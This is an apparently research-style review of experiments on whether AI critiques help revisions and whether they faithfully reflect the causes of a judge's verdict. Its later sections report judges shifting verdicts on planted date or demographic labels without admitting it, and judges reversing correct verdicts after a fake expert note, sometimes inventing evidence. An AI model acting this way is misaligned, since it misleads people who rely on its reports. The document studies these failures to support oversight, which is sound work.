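Testing the answer alone is as important as testing the list of errors alone. If the answer alone works as well as the full feedback, the list adds nothing. If the list alone works better than the generic text, its content helps even when there is no solution to copy.

Removing the solution from a critique is harder when the critique identifies the flaw by giving the correction. "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game" criticizes the Minecraft summary by supplying the missing fact. Without that fact, it becomes the much weaker criticism "The answer describes the setting incorrectly". The addition task that Saunders and colleagues used has the same problem. An experimenter can keep the position of the wrong digit and remove its correct value, but the experiment then tests only whether knowing the location helps.

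Chang and Geng's best results come from critiques that could have revealed something about the right answer. They based the critiques on the benchmark's own explanations and told the models that their answers were incorrect. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 90.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 31.4% when asked "Are you sure?". The 59-point difference combines the effects of the critique's content, being told the answer was wrong, and whatever the explanations revealed about the right answer. Chang and Geng describe these conditions as favourable and report separate tests in which the critic saw neither the explanation nor the right answer.

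### Equal computation

A fair comparison gives the reviser as much computation as the critique took, but uses it for something other than a critique. For example, Saunders and colleagues tried picking the best of eight direct revisions.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and refine each one over four rounds, then chose the final answer by majority vote. In each round, the model continued or rewrote its solution, criticised it and corrected it. In a second condition, they removed only the critique. The critiques added between 0 and 6.7 points across two models and five sets of problems.

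A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 29.4% of MATH-500 with a majority vote over eight solutions. Repeated revision without critiques raised this to 55.6%, and adding critiques raised it to 58.0%. The critiques therefore account for 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. Critiques had their largest effect with the same model on AIME25, where they added 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30.

Bilal and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of extra computation, although they say that the critiques helped "rather than merely increasing the token budget". The full method makes 104 model calls per problem, with eight to write the first solutions and then three for each solution in each of four rounds. Without critiques, it makes 72. The simple vote makes eight, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not scale it to the same computation. They could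 have isolated the effect of the critiques by giving the version without critiques another 32 calls for more solutions or more rounds of revision.

If a program picks out a correct answer from many attempts, a fair test applies the same program to both the revisions and the fresh attempts. Fifteen attempts are much more useful when something outside the model can recognise a correct one.

### GPT-4 on three formal tasks

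Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, made this comparison with GPT-4. They chose tasks in which a program can check any answer:

- In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.
- In planning, it must list the steps to rearrange a set of blocks. The planning task came in two versions, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problem with unfamiliar words.

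GPT-4 tried 100 problems of each kind and could revise up to 15 times. Either GPT-4 or the program judged each attempt and supplied the feedback. In another condition, GPT-4 received the original question again each time, with no feedback or record of its earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

| Condition in Stechly and colleagues (2024) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
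|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program says only that the answer is wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program names all errors | Not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, checked by the program | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, checked by the program | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

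Self-critique lowered accuracy in three of the four columns, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings.

With the program as judge, accuracy rose in every column, and in three of them the feedback's content hardly mattered. Fresh attempts did about as well as revisions. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement came from many attempts and a reliable judge.

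Blocksworld is an exception that deserves more discussion than it gets in the paper. Self-critique raised accuracy there from 40% to 55%. Naming the first error raised it from 60% to 87%, a difference far too large to be due to chance, and the result also beats 25 fresh attempts. The content of the feedback clearly mattered on this task. GPT-4 may have been able to act on a specific error because it was already fairly good at the task.

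*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 criticised its own graph colourings, often complaining about connections that weren't in the graph. Only one of its 100 final answers was right, but in 40 cases it had produced a correct colouring at some point, so a program that stopped it at the right moment would have raised the score to 40%. Accurate feedback from a program gave nearly the same result, so true and false critiques were about equally useful in this experiment. Making 15 independent attempts also gave nearly the same result.

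### What revisers do with correct feedback

GPT-4's results don't show how later models use feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or certain words in certain positions. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, so the critiques were always correct and complete. The model could revise up to eight times.

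Success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The strongest recent models can follow exact feedback almost perfectly on such tasks. The experiment doesn't show that they needed exact feedback, because Jiang and colleagues didn't test the models with a program that returned only "wrong".

The weaker models often failed even though the feedback specified exactly what to fix. Model size explained only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, while the much larger Qwen3 32B succeeded in 56.0%. First-draft quality also explained only part of it. When several models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B beat three others by 42.5 to 77.1 points. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged whether the feedback was to cut ten words or add twenty.

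*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models can keep wrong answers on reasoning problems too, even after targeted critiques from a critic with access to the right answer. The researchers ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but could not identify the cause. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only a little.

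A weak reviser can also make an answer worse when acting on a good critique. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their smallest reviser made an answer worse. In 41 of them the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed parts of the answer that had been right. A 32-billion-parameter reviser did better with the same critiques, usually making only the necessary changes.

If a critique produces no gain, the reviser may therefore be at fault. Testing the reviser with known-correct critiques can show whether it is. In the invented example, own critiques led to 58% correct answers and swapped critiques to 57%. If known-correct critiques also lead to 57%, this reviser doesn't benefit from any critique's content, and the experiment can't show whether the self-critiques were good. If they lead to 59%, the self-critiques produced half of the possible two-point gain over swapped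 critiques. If they lead to 80%, the self-critiques produced only one point of a possible 23, and most of them were probably wrong or too vague.

A critique can improve a revision only slightly when the reviser can find the flaws without it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well two models improved 2,000 deliberately corrupted responses with and without feedback on the flaws. The large model succeeded in 86.3% of cases without feedback and 95.6% with it, a gain of 9.3 percentage points. The small model succeeded in 42.7% and 77.9%, a gain of 35.2 points. On more natural examples, where flaws were harder to fix, feedback added 19 points for the large model and 27 for the small one.

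### Whether the author of the answer matters

A model might reject a valid critique because the answer is its own, or accept a bad one because of who wrote it. To test for either effect, an experimenter can keep the answer and critique the same and change only what the model is told about who wrote them.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They collected 85 drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to write everything in capital letters, and used a program to find one edit per draft that fixed a violation without breaking another rule. Either the model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit in that same conversation, or a different model decided in a new one. Neither model was told that the edit had passed a check.

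Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, and the other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits. The difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7) gives no sign that models defend their own writing. The test used four mid-tier models and simple rules, and models may be more protective of their style or arguments.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since the second model had not written the draft and was also a different model. Rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5% for the models that wrote the drafts and from 8.8% to 43.6% for the other models. Some of the other models were evidently just stricter. A cleaner test would be to give the draft back to the same model in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it.

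An earlier pilot changed only whether the draft was labeled as the model's own or as another AI model's. Models accepted 44.3% of edits to drafts labeled as their own and 43.5% of edits to drafts labeled as another model's. The comparison covered only 11 drafts, and a label may have less effect than a conversation in which the model wrote the text.

Guey and Bougault also asked the models for their reasons. In 38 of the 39 cases where the model that wrote the text rejected an edit, it cited a problem with the edit, such as a name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. It said only once that it preferred the original. Guey and Bougault conclude that models reject edits to their own text because they notice flaws rather than because they prefer what they wrote. But a model that preferred its own text could also look for a flaw in the edit and give that as its reason.

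## How a critique can help without being faithful, and be faithful without helping

A well-controlled experiment can show that a critique's content improved an answer, but not that the content was the reason for the judge's verdict. The reviser writes the new answer from the question, the first answer and the critique, so whatever led the judge to its verdict can affect the new answer only through the critique's words.

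### Why critique gain can't identify the cause of a verdict

Consider again two judges that write identical critiques of the same answers, although one rejects the answers for their factual errors and the other for their length. If one reviser works from both sets of critiques, the revisions will be equally good on average. In symbols,

critique gain = E[q(R(x, y₀, c))] − E[q(R(x, y₀))]

where x is the question, y₀ the first answer, c the critique, R the reviser's new answer, q its quality and E an average. The cause of the verdict appears nowhere in the formula. The two judges therefore have the same critique gain, even if every one of their verdicts had a different cause.

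The argument assumes that both judges' critiques go to the same reviser. If each judge revises its own answers, the gains may differ, for example because the judge that dislikes length also writes shorter revisions. But the gains could equally differ because one model knows more than the other, so a difference wouldn't show the cause either.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind some tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Two judges can violate this assumption if one rejects long answers and the other rejects answers with errors. They will agree on a whole test set if every long answer in it contains an error and no short answer does. They disagree only on a long answer without errors or a short answer with one, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to change the answer and ask for a new verdict.

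Training a model to write critiques doesn't necessarily make them reflect what caused its verdicts. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to imitate critiques written by people. This teaches a model what a labeler would object to, which may differ from what affected the model's own score.

### What a gain does show

A defender of the test can reply that a large gain is hard to explain if the critiques are fabricated. Suppose the critiques improve answers more than direct revision, generic advice, critiques of other answers, a bare error signal or equal computation, even after the experimenter removes any stated solutions. They must contain information about the particular answer. A model that invented its complaints would include this information only by luck, and the gain from critiques of other answers shows how much luck can achieve. The simplest explanation is that the model noticed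 the flaw and rejected the answer because of it.

Few experiments include all these comparisons. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) includes one of them, in a study of critics for AI agents that shop online or carry out simulated science experiments. In one early stage of training, a second attempt raised the reward by 2.82 with a critique and by 0.32 without one. Both used the same amount of generated text, so extra attempts don't explain the larger gain. Generic advice might still explain it.

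Even a critique that helps more than every comparison may be unfaithful. While writing it, the model can re-examine the answer and find a real flaw that had nothing to do with its verdict.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of critiques that are faithful, t the share of faithful critiques that name a real flaw, and b the share of unfaithful critiques that do. Suppose naming a real flaw raises the chance of a correct revision by h, and other critiques have no effect. Then

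critique gain = h × [f × t + (1 − f) × b]

Suppose h is 0.3 and the measured gain is 0.21, so the part in brackets equals 0.7. A model that always reports its actual reasons would produce this result if 70% of those reasons are real flaws, and so would a model that never reports them but finds a real flaw 70% of the time when it looks again.

Faithful critiques produce a larger gain than unfaithful ones only if t is greater than b. As models get better at finding flaws on a fresh look, b rises, and a gain becomes weaker evidence of faithfulness and can even be evidence against it. For example, if other tests had shown that only 10% of the judge's actual reasons were real flaws, a gain of 0.21 would mean that at most a third of its critiques were faithful.

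The reply does show that the model could detect the flaw when it wrote the critique. That fits one of the meanings of "actual reasons" given at the start, but it is weaker than showing that the flaw caused the verdict.

### Four versions of the Minecraft critique

The Minecraft summary can illustrate all four combinations of faithful and useful. A critique counts as useful here if the revision is a better summary of the setting. In three of the four cases below, the judge calls the summary "flawed" only because it is short.

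| | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | **Cause:** the missing video game. **Critique:** "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The reviser adds Minecraft. The summary improves and the verdict changes to "good". | **Cause:** the summary's length. **Critique:** "The answer is too short." The reviser adds two sentences about the king. The setting is still wrong, but the verdict changes to "good". |
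| Unfaithful | **Cause:** the summary's length. **Critique:** "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The reviser adds Minecraft. The summary improves, but it is barely longer and the verdict stays "flawed". | **Cause:** the summary's length. **Critique:** "The answer should say which country the kingdom is in." The reviser invents a country. The summary gets worse and the verdict stays "flawed". |

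Both useful cases have the same critique and the same revision, so critique gain can't distinguish them, but the judge's verdict on the revised summary can. An experimenter who kept only critiques with a positive gain would also discard "The answer is too short", the one critique in the table that reveals the judge's bias.

A critique's usefulness also depends on which model revises the answer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely and improved the same drafts more. Larger critics wrote critiques that a grader scored higher, but with the same reviser, these critiques improved the drafts only slightly more on average. A different reviser can therefore make a useless critique useful without making it any more faithful, because the judge reached its verdict before the revision.

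The same study proposes a stricter measure of usefulness than critique gain. A grader reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision, then scores whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect improved. This prevents a critique from getting credit when the reviser ignores it and improves something else. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on this score produced better results than a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training. But the two useful Minecraft cases would still get the same score, because the grader reads the same text in both.

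### When either of two flaws is enough

A faithful critique can also fail to change the verdict when the verdict is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause, and the critique leaves one out. In the earlier example, the judge rejects the summary both for omitting the video game and for its sentences about the characters. If the critique truthfully names only the video game and the reviser adds it, the judge will still reject the summary.

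The new verdict is the same as in the unfaithful but useful case, so an experimenter who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the critique was unfaithful. To prevent this mistake, the experimenter can run a second test, correcting everything except the omission. If the judge still rejects the summary, the omission alone is enough to cause a rejection.

Critique gain can also miss the value of such a critique. If a program has two bugs and fails its tests until both are fixed, a critique that leads the reviser to fix only one earns no credit. A score that gave partial credit would show the improvement.

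### Recourse validity

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often a true reason fails to help because other reasons for the decision remain. An external rule system made each decision and a language model explained it, so the explanations were not self-critiques. The true reasons follow from the rules and can be calculated exactly, which nobody can do for a language model's own verdict.

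In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets were too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, the rules will still exclude it because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing the request itself. For a student who wants a particular grant, for example, applying for a different one doesn't count as such a change. Formally, let D(x) be the decision on application x, and let Δ be the set of cited facts, excluding those that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if D(y) = allow for some application y that differs from x only in Δ.

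With the request fixed, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ is a hitting set, meaning that it includes at least one fact from every reason. If Δ misses a reason, all the facts in that reason stay the same, and so does the refusal. Conversely, if no change to Δ can reverse the decision, the remaining facts guarantee refusal, so they contain a reason that Δ misses.

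The housing application has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, so citing only the assets fails. If the reasons were {A, B} and {B, C}, citing B alone would work because both contain it. If they were {A, B} and {C, D}, citing A and C would work, even though the explanation would state neither reason in full.

The study used seven rule systems. Four control access to software, and three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, 95–100% of refusals with at least two reasons had no single true reason that was enough. In the seventh, the reasons share a fact, so any one of them is enough. These figures count all possible combinations of facts equally and don't measure how often real applicants have several reasons against them.

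Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations based on 420 refusals. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited. One person labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels gave the same result for recourse validity as the model's extractions in 95% of cases.

For the 11 smallest models, citing a true reason was a good predictor of whether an explanation would work when the refusal had only one reason (AUROC 0.93), but not when it had several (0.49). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. Across all 20 models, the AUROC for refusals with several reasons was also 0.49. Explanations that stated one reason in full worked 49% of the time, about as often as those that stated none in full (48%). Those that stated at least two in full worked 75% of the time.

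The five frontier models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better, giving recourse-valid explanations for 92–99% of the refusals chosen for having several reasons. But all groups did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Reasons for refusal, with the request fixed | 11 small open models | Four open models with extended reasoning | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 100% | 100% |
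| Two | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The frontier models succeeded 99% of the time with two reasons and 84% of the time with four. If they missed each reason independently at the same rate in both cases, they would succeed about 98% of the time with four, so they probably leave out a larger share of the reasons when there are many. This may be partly because the prompt asked for only two to four sentences. An instruction to name every rule raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had been below 90%.

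The results also suggest that it is better to ask graders whether acting on an explanation would work than whether its reasons are correct. When asked about correctness, three grading models gave 84–89% of explanations one of the top two ratings, and these ratings barely separated explanations that worked from those that didn't (AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. These graders could read the rules, whereas a grader of self-critiques has no list of what would change the judge's verdict.

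Recourse validity is a lenient test because it counts any possible change to the cited facts. Arunkumar V also asked three of the smaller models to tell applicants exactly what to change, then made those changes and reran the rules. Only 17–21% of the explanations led to approval, although 25–34% were recourse-valid.

A recourse-valid explanation can also be unfaithful. An explanation that cites every fact the applicant can change is recourse-valid whenever any explanation can be, even if most of those facts were irrelevant to the decision. Similarly, a critique with 30 complaints may lead to a revision that the judge accepts, even though the critique doesn't show which complaint mattered.

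Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of their own outputs, partly because those outputs vary from run to run. They propose judging such explanations by whether people can act on them, and Arunkumar V presents recourse validity as one exact way to do so. That standard is reasonable for an applicant who wants a different decision, but an auditor who wants to know whether a judge rejects answers for their length still needs a test of faithfulness.

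### Changing a model's own decision

Without a list of rules, researchers have to estimate a model's reasons by changing its input. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models make decisions and name the three factors that influenced them most. The models rated how risky a prompt was from 1 to 5 in one task and matched clients with financial advisers in the other.

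The researchers measured each factor's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the decision changes when only that factor changes. Sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when they keep that factor and remove the others. In the overdetermined Minecraft case, the missing video game would have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so a test of necessity alone would count a truthful critique as false.

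For risk ratings, the models' rankings of their three factors had an average correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. For the choice of adviser, both averages were about 0.35. The models also omitted influential factors. In the adviser task, at least one unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest named one on necessity in 57.6% of cases and on sufficiency in 58.1%. For risk ratings, this happened in 25.8% and 8.9% of cases.

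The adviser figures look worse partly because they compare the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials. The three named factors had almost the same average necessity as the three strongest unnamed ones (0.584 against 0.561). The three factors a risk judge names may therefore give an auditor useful clues, but the auditor can't assume those three mattered most.

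Models can also try to state what would reverse their decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a person with a given age and education earns more than $50,000. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and their average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%.

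A critique can also help without being faithful if it recommends a sweeping change. "Rewrite the whole summary" may well lead to a revision the judge accepts, but it doesn't identify what the judge disliked. A critique that proposes a small, specific change is more informative if the change reverses the verdict, but Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that models often propose small changes that don't.

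Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Kalyvas and colleagues included models as small as one billion.

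Kalyvas and colleagues also had models first name the main reasons for a classification and then edit the corresponding parts of the text. The edits overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked as important, but they reversed fewer of the models' own classifications, which made the explanations a poorer guide to the models' behaviour.

### Training on revisions and on verdicts

Rewarding a critic for useful critiques doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on school mathematics problems and first rewarded it based only on the revised answers. Rewarding correct revisions, or improvement over the first answer, produced a cautious critic that preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones. These two rewards differ only by the score of the first answer, which the critique can't change, so their similar effects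 aren't surprising.

The researchers then gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one. The critic corrected more errors but did little to protect right answers. With each of the three rewards, it got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues got better results by first training the critic to give correct verdicts, then adding the reward for revisions to the reward for correct verdicts.

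*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports a similar result for generating web pages. Rewarding a critic both for telling good pages from bad and for writing useful critiques worked better than rewarding either alone. But even a combined reward doesn't depend on why the critic reached its verdict. A critic that recognises wrong answers by their length earns the same reward for a correct verdict as one that finds the error.

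Zhang and colleagues tested whether better judgements lead to better models when the judge's verdicts provide the training reward. They trained two small models separately on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. With two tests in each field, this gave 16 combinations of model, judge and test. They compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

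Verdict-first judging gave the best average result, or tied for the best, in 12 of the 16 settings, but this depended on the judge.

| Judge in Zhang and colleagues | Settings | Verdict first was best | Critique first was best | Verdict only was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The advantage was clear only for the smaller judge, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In a further check with 7-billion-parameter models, verdict-first judging beat critique-first judging on three of four tests but did worse on the fourth, scoring 0.498 against 0.533.

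In 12 settings, training went better when the judge gave a verdict followed by a critique than when it gave only a verdict, and in one setting the two tied. The text of the critiques could not have contributed to this improvement, however convincing it was, because it came after the verdict and only the verdict affected the reward. Asking for an explanation may have changed how the judge reached its verdict, or the difference may be partly chance.

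Zhang and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of critiques that supported their verdicts. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged this after reading the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. A critique had to justify every part of the criterion to support "true", but needed to identify only one missing or inadequate part to support "false".

Verdict-first judging was more consistent than critique-first judging in seven of eight settings. This doesn't show that its critiques were more faithful, because a judge that has already written "false" can look for a missing part to mention. The check also doesn't show whether a critique that names one missing part omits another that was enough for rejection.

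The researchers found that more accurate judgements didn't always produce better training. They compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings gave better average test results in 10 of 16 settings, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Yet that judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings where the researchers measured its accuracy. Across both judges, the critiques were also less consistent with the ratings than with the verdicts in seven of eight settings.

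The likely explanation is that ratings distinguish more responses. The training method compares eight responses to the same question, and the model learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. With three equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only four rewards, while ratings allow 31. Ratings reduced the number of tied responses in all eight settings. The accuracy comparison is imperfect because only ratings get partial credit for being close. Still, the judge that trains the best model may not be the one with the most accurate verdicts or the most consistent critiques.

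Zhang and colleagues also used judges to guide revisions without further training. A judge read the marking criteria and chose one to three areas for improvement from a fixed list of eight. In a separate prompt that left out the criteria, it turned those choices into written feedback. Revised responses scored 1.1 to 22.8 points higher than the first ones in all eight settings, although the researchers didn't compare them with revisions made without feedback. The feedback could therefore be useful even if the judge no longer had the information needed to explain why it had chosen those areas.

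## Planting an influence and checking whether the critique mentions it

A planted-cue test adds an irrelevant detail to the prompt and checks whether the critique mentions it. The experimenter supplies a possible cause because the critique's text doesn't reveal what caused the verdict. If the detail changes the verdict and the critique doesn't mention it, the critique has left out something that affected the verdict, even if the rest of it is correct or useful.

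### The procedure and two rates

The usual version has the judge compare two answers to the same question:

1. The experimenter attaches a label to each answer, for example "written in 2025" to answer 1 and "written in 1950" to answer 2.
2. The judge picks the better answer and gives a reason.
3. The experimenter swaps the labels, keeps the answers and their order the same, and asks again in a new prompt.
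4. After many pairs, the experimenter counts the verdicts that changed and the reasons that mention the labels.

The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after the swap. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written reasons that mention the label.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and swapping the date labels changes 24 verdicts. In 20 of these pairs the judge chose whichever answer was labelled 2025, and in the other four it chose the one labelled 1950. The verdict shift rate is 24%, and the net shift towards newer answers is 20 − 4 = 16 points. The judge wrote 200 reasons, two for each pair, and 30 of them mention the dates, so the acknowledgment rate is 15%. But only six of those 30 are among the 48 reasons for the pairs whose verdicts changed. The rate that matters for faithfulness is therefore 6/48, or 12.5%, because the label made no difference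 in the other pairs and there was no influence to acknowledge.

The same test works for a critique of a single answer. The experimenter could tell the judge in one prompt that a novelist wrote the Minecraft summary, and in another that a schoolchild did. If the probability of "flawed" rises from 0.55 with the first prompt to 0.80 with the second, and both critiques mention only the video game, the second critique has left out part of the reason for the judge's score.

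### From hints to labels

The method comes from research on the reasoning that models write before an answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards certain answers, for example with sample questions whose correct option was always the same letter. The models' reasoning justified the biased answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions given to two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% among open-weight reasoning models, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

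### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six models acting as judges. They compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum (the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of creative texts (LitBench). The labels described each text's source or date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Each model gave its choice, then a brief reason.

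The results for dates are below. A positive shift means that the judge favoured texts labelled 2025 over texts labelled 1950.

| Judge in Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) | Shift, factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Shift, creative writing | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
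| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the dates on either dataset, although its shift on creative writing was 71 points.

The study defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but its tables give the net shift, which can be much smaller. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study of two judges, found the same 30-point shift for GPT-4o and published the selection rates behind it. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, so at least 30 verdicts must have changed. The total could be as high as 86, with 58 changing towards the newer label and 28 towards the older one. Even then, the shift is too large to be due to chance (z = 30/√86, or about 3.2).

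GPT-4o's result is the easiest to interpret because it never mentioned the dates, so its reasons omitted them in every pair where they had changed the verdict. Qwen3-235B's 57% is harder to interpret because the acknowledgment rate covers all the reasons, including those for pairs where the verdict stayed the same. For example, if it wrote 200 reasons, 114 mentioned the dates and 86 did not. If the swap changed the verdict in 32 pairs, those pairs account for 64 reasons, which could all be among the 114 or all among the 86. Qwen3-235B may therefore have mentioned the dates in all of the pairs where they changed the verdict, or in none of them.

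Models also cited ethnicity labels that had little or no net effect on their answers. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the labels in 46% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, but the net shifts were −3 and 0 points. Cheah and colleagues count citing a label that had no effect as unfaithful too, so a high acknowledgment rate alone doesn't show that a model's reasons are faithful.

How often the judges acknowledged a label also depended on the task. Averaged over all labels and judges, shifts were larger on creative writing than on factual answers (23 points against 18), but mentions were rarer (2% against 10%). Qwen3-235B favoured creative texts attributed to "educated" authors by 74 points. It mentioned education in 13% of its reasons on creative texts and 76% of its reasons on factual answers.

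Some of these labels may be somewhat relevant. A scientific explanation dated 1950 might well be out of date, and a judge could reasonably take that into account. This weakens the case that the judge is biased, but a critique that leaves out the date is still unfaithful if the date affected the judgment, even for a good reason.

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively insensitive to gender labels, because the net shifts ranged only from about −6 to 4 points. This rules out a large gender bias, but the experiment could have missed a small one, because with 100 pairs McNemar's test can't detect a shift smaller than six points at the usual threshold. Even if five verdicts changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce such a result 6% of the time.

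### Newer models

Newer judges follow planted cues too. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that could run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work. The planted cue was a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and found that it did or didn't meet all the requirements, whichever contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. Every judge reversed some of its correct verdicts on all five datasets, and up to 40% in the worst case.

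In one example, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, both with and without the note, but with the note it still marked the agent as having failed. Three grading models compared the runs and found that in 67–75% of the Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated as before, wrote down the correct conclusion and then gave the opposite verdict. In other cases, judges invented evidence or stopped investigating early.

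Some of these failures are easier for a reader to notice than others. A critique that lists all 200 rows as present and then fails the agent contradicts itself, whether or not it mentions the expert. An invented fault is harder to spot because it looks like any other criticism. The classification doesn't depend on whether the critique mentions the note, so it shows that newer judges follow such cues, but not how often their critiques mention them.

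Brown and colleagues compared the majority of three verdicts given with the note to the majority of three given without it, and attributed any difference to the note. Some of the differences could still be due to chance. If a judge gets a particular item right 70% of the time without a note, the majority of three verdicts will be wrong 22% of the time, so two sets of three can disagree even when neither includes a note. Repeating the condition without a note would show how often the majority verdict changes by chance.

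Adding one instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes from 18% to 5%. This makes the judge more accurate but leaves fewer changed verdicts, which are the only cases that can show whether its critiques mention a cue it followed. If only five verdicts change and none of the five critiques mentions the cue, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true mention rate is 45%. With 30 changed verdicts and no mentions, the limit falls to about 10%. For judges that resist weak cues, the experimenter needs stronger cues or many more pairs. With Sonnet 4.6, notes that stated a conclusion confidently had a larger effect than hedged ones, and a note that named a source but stated no conclusion had no more effect than filler text of the same length.

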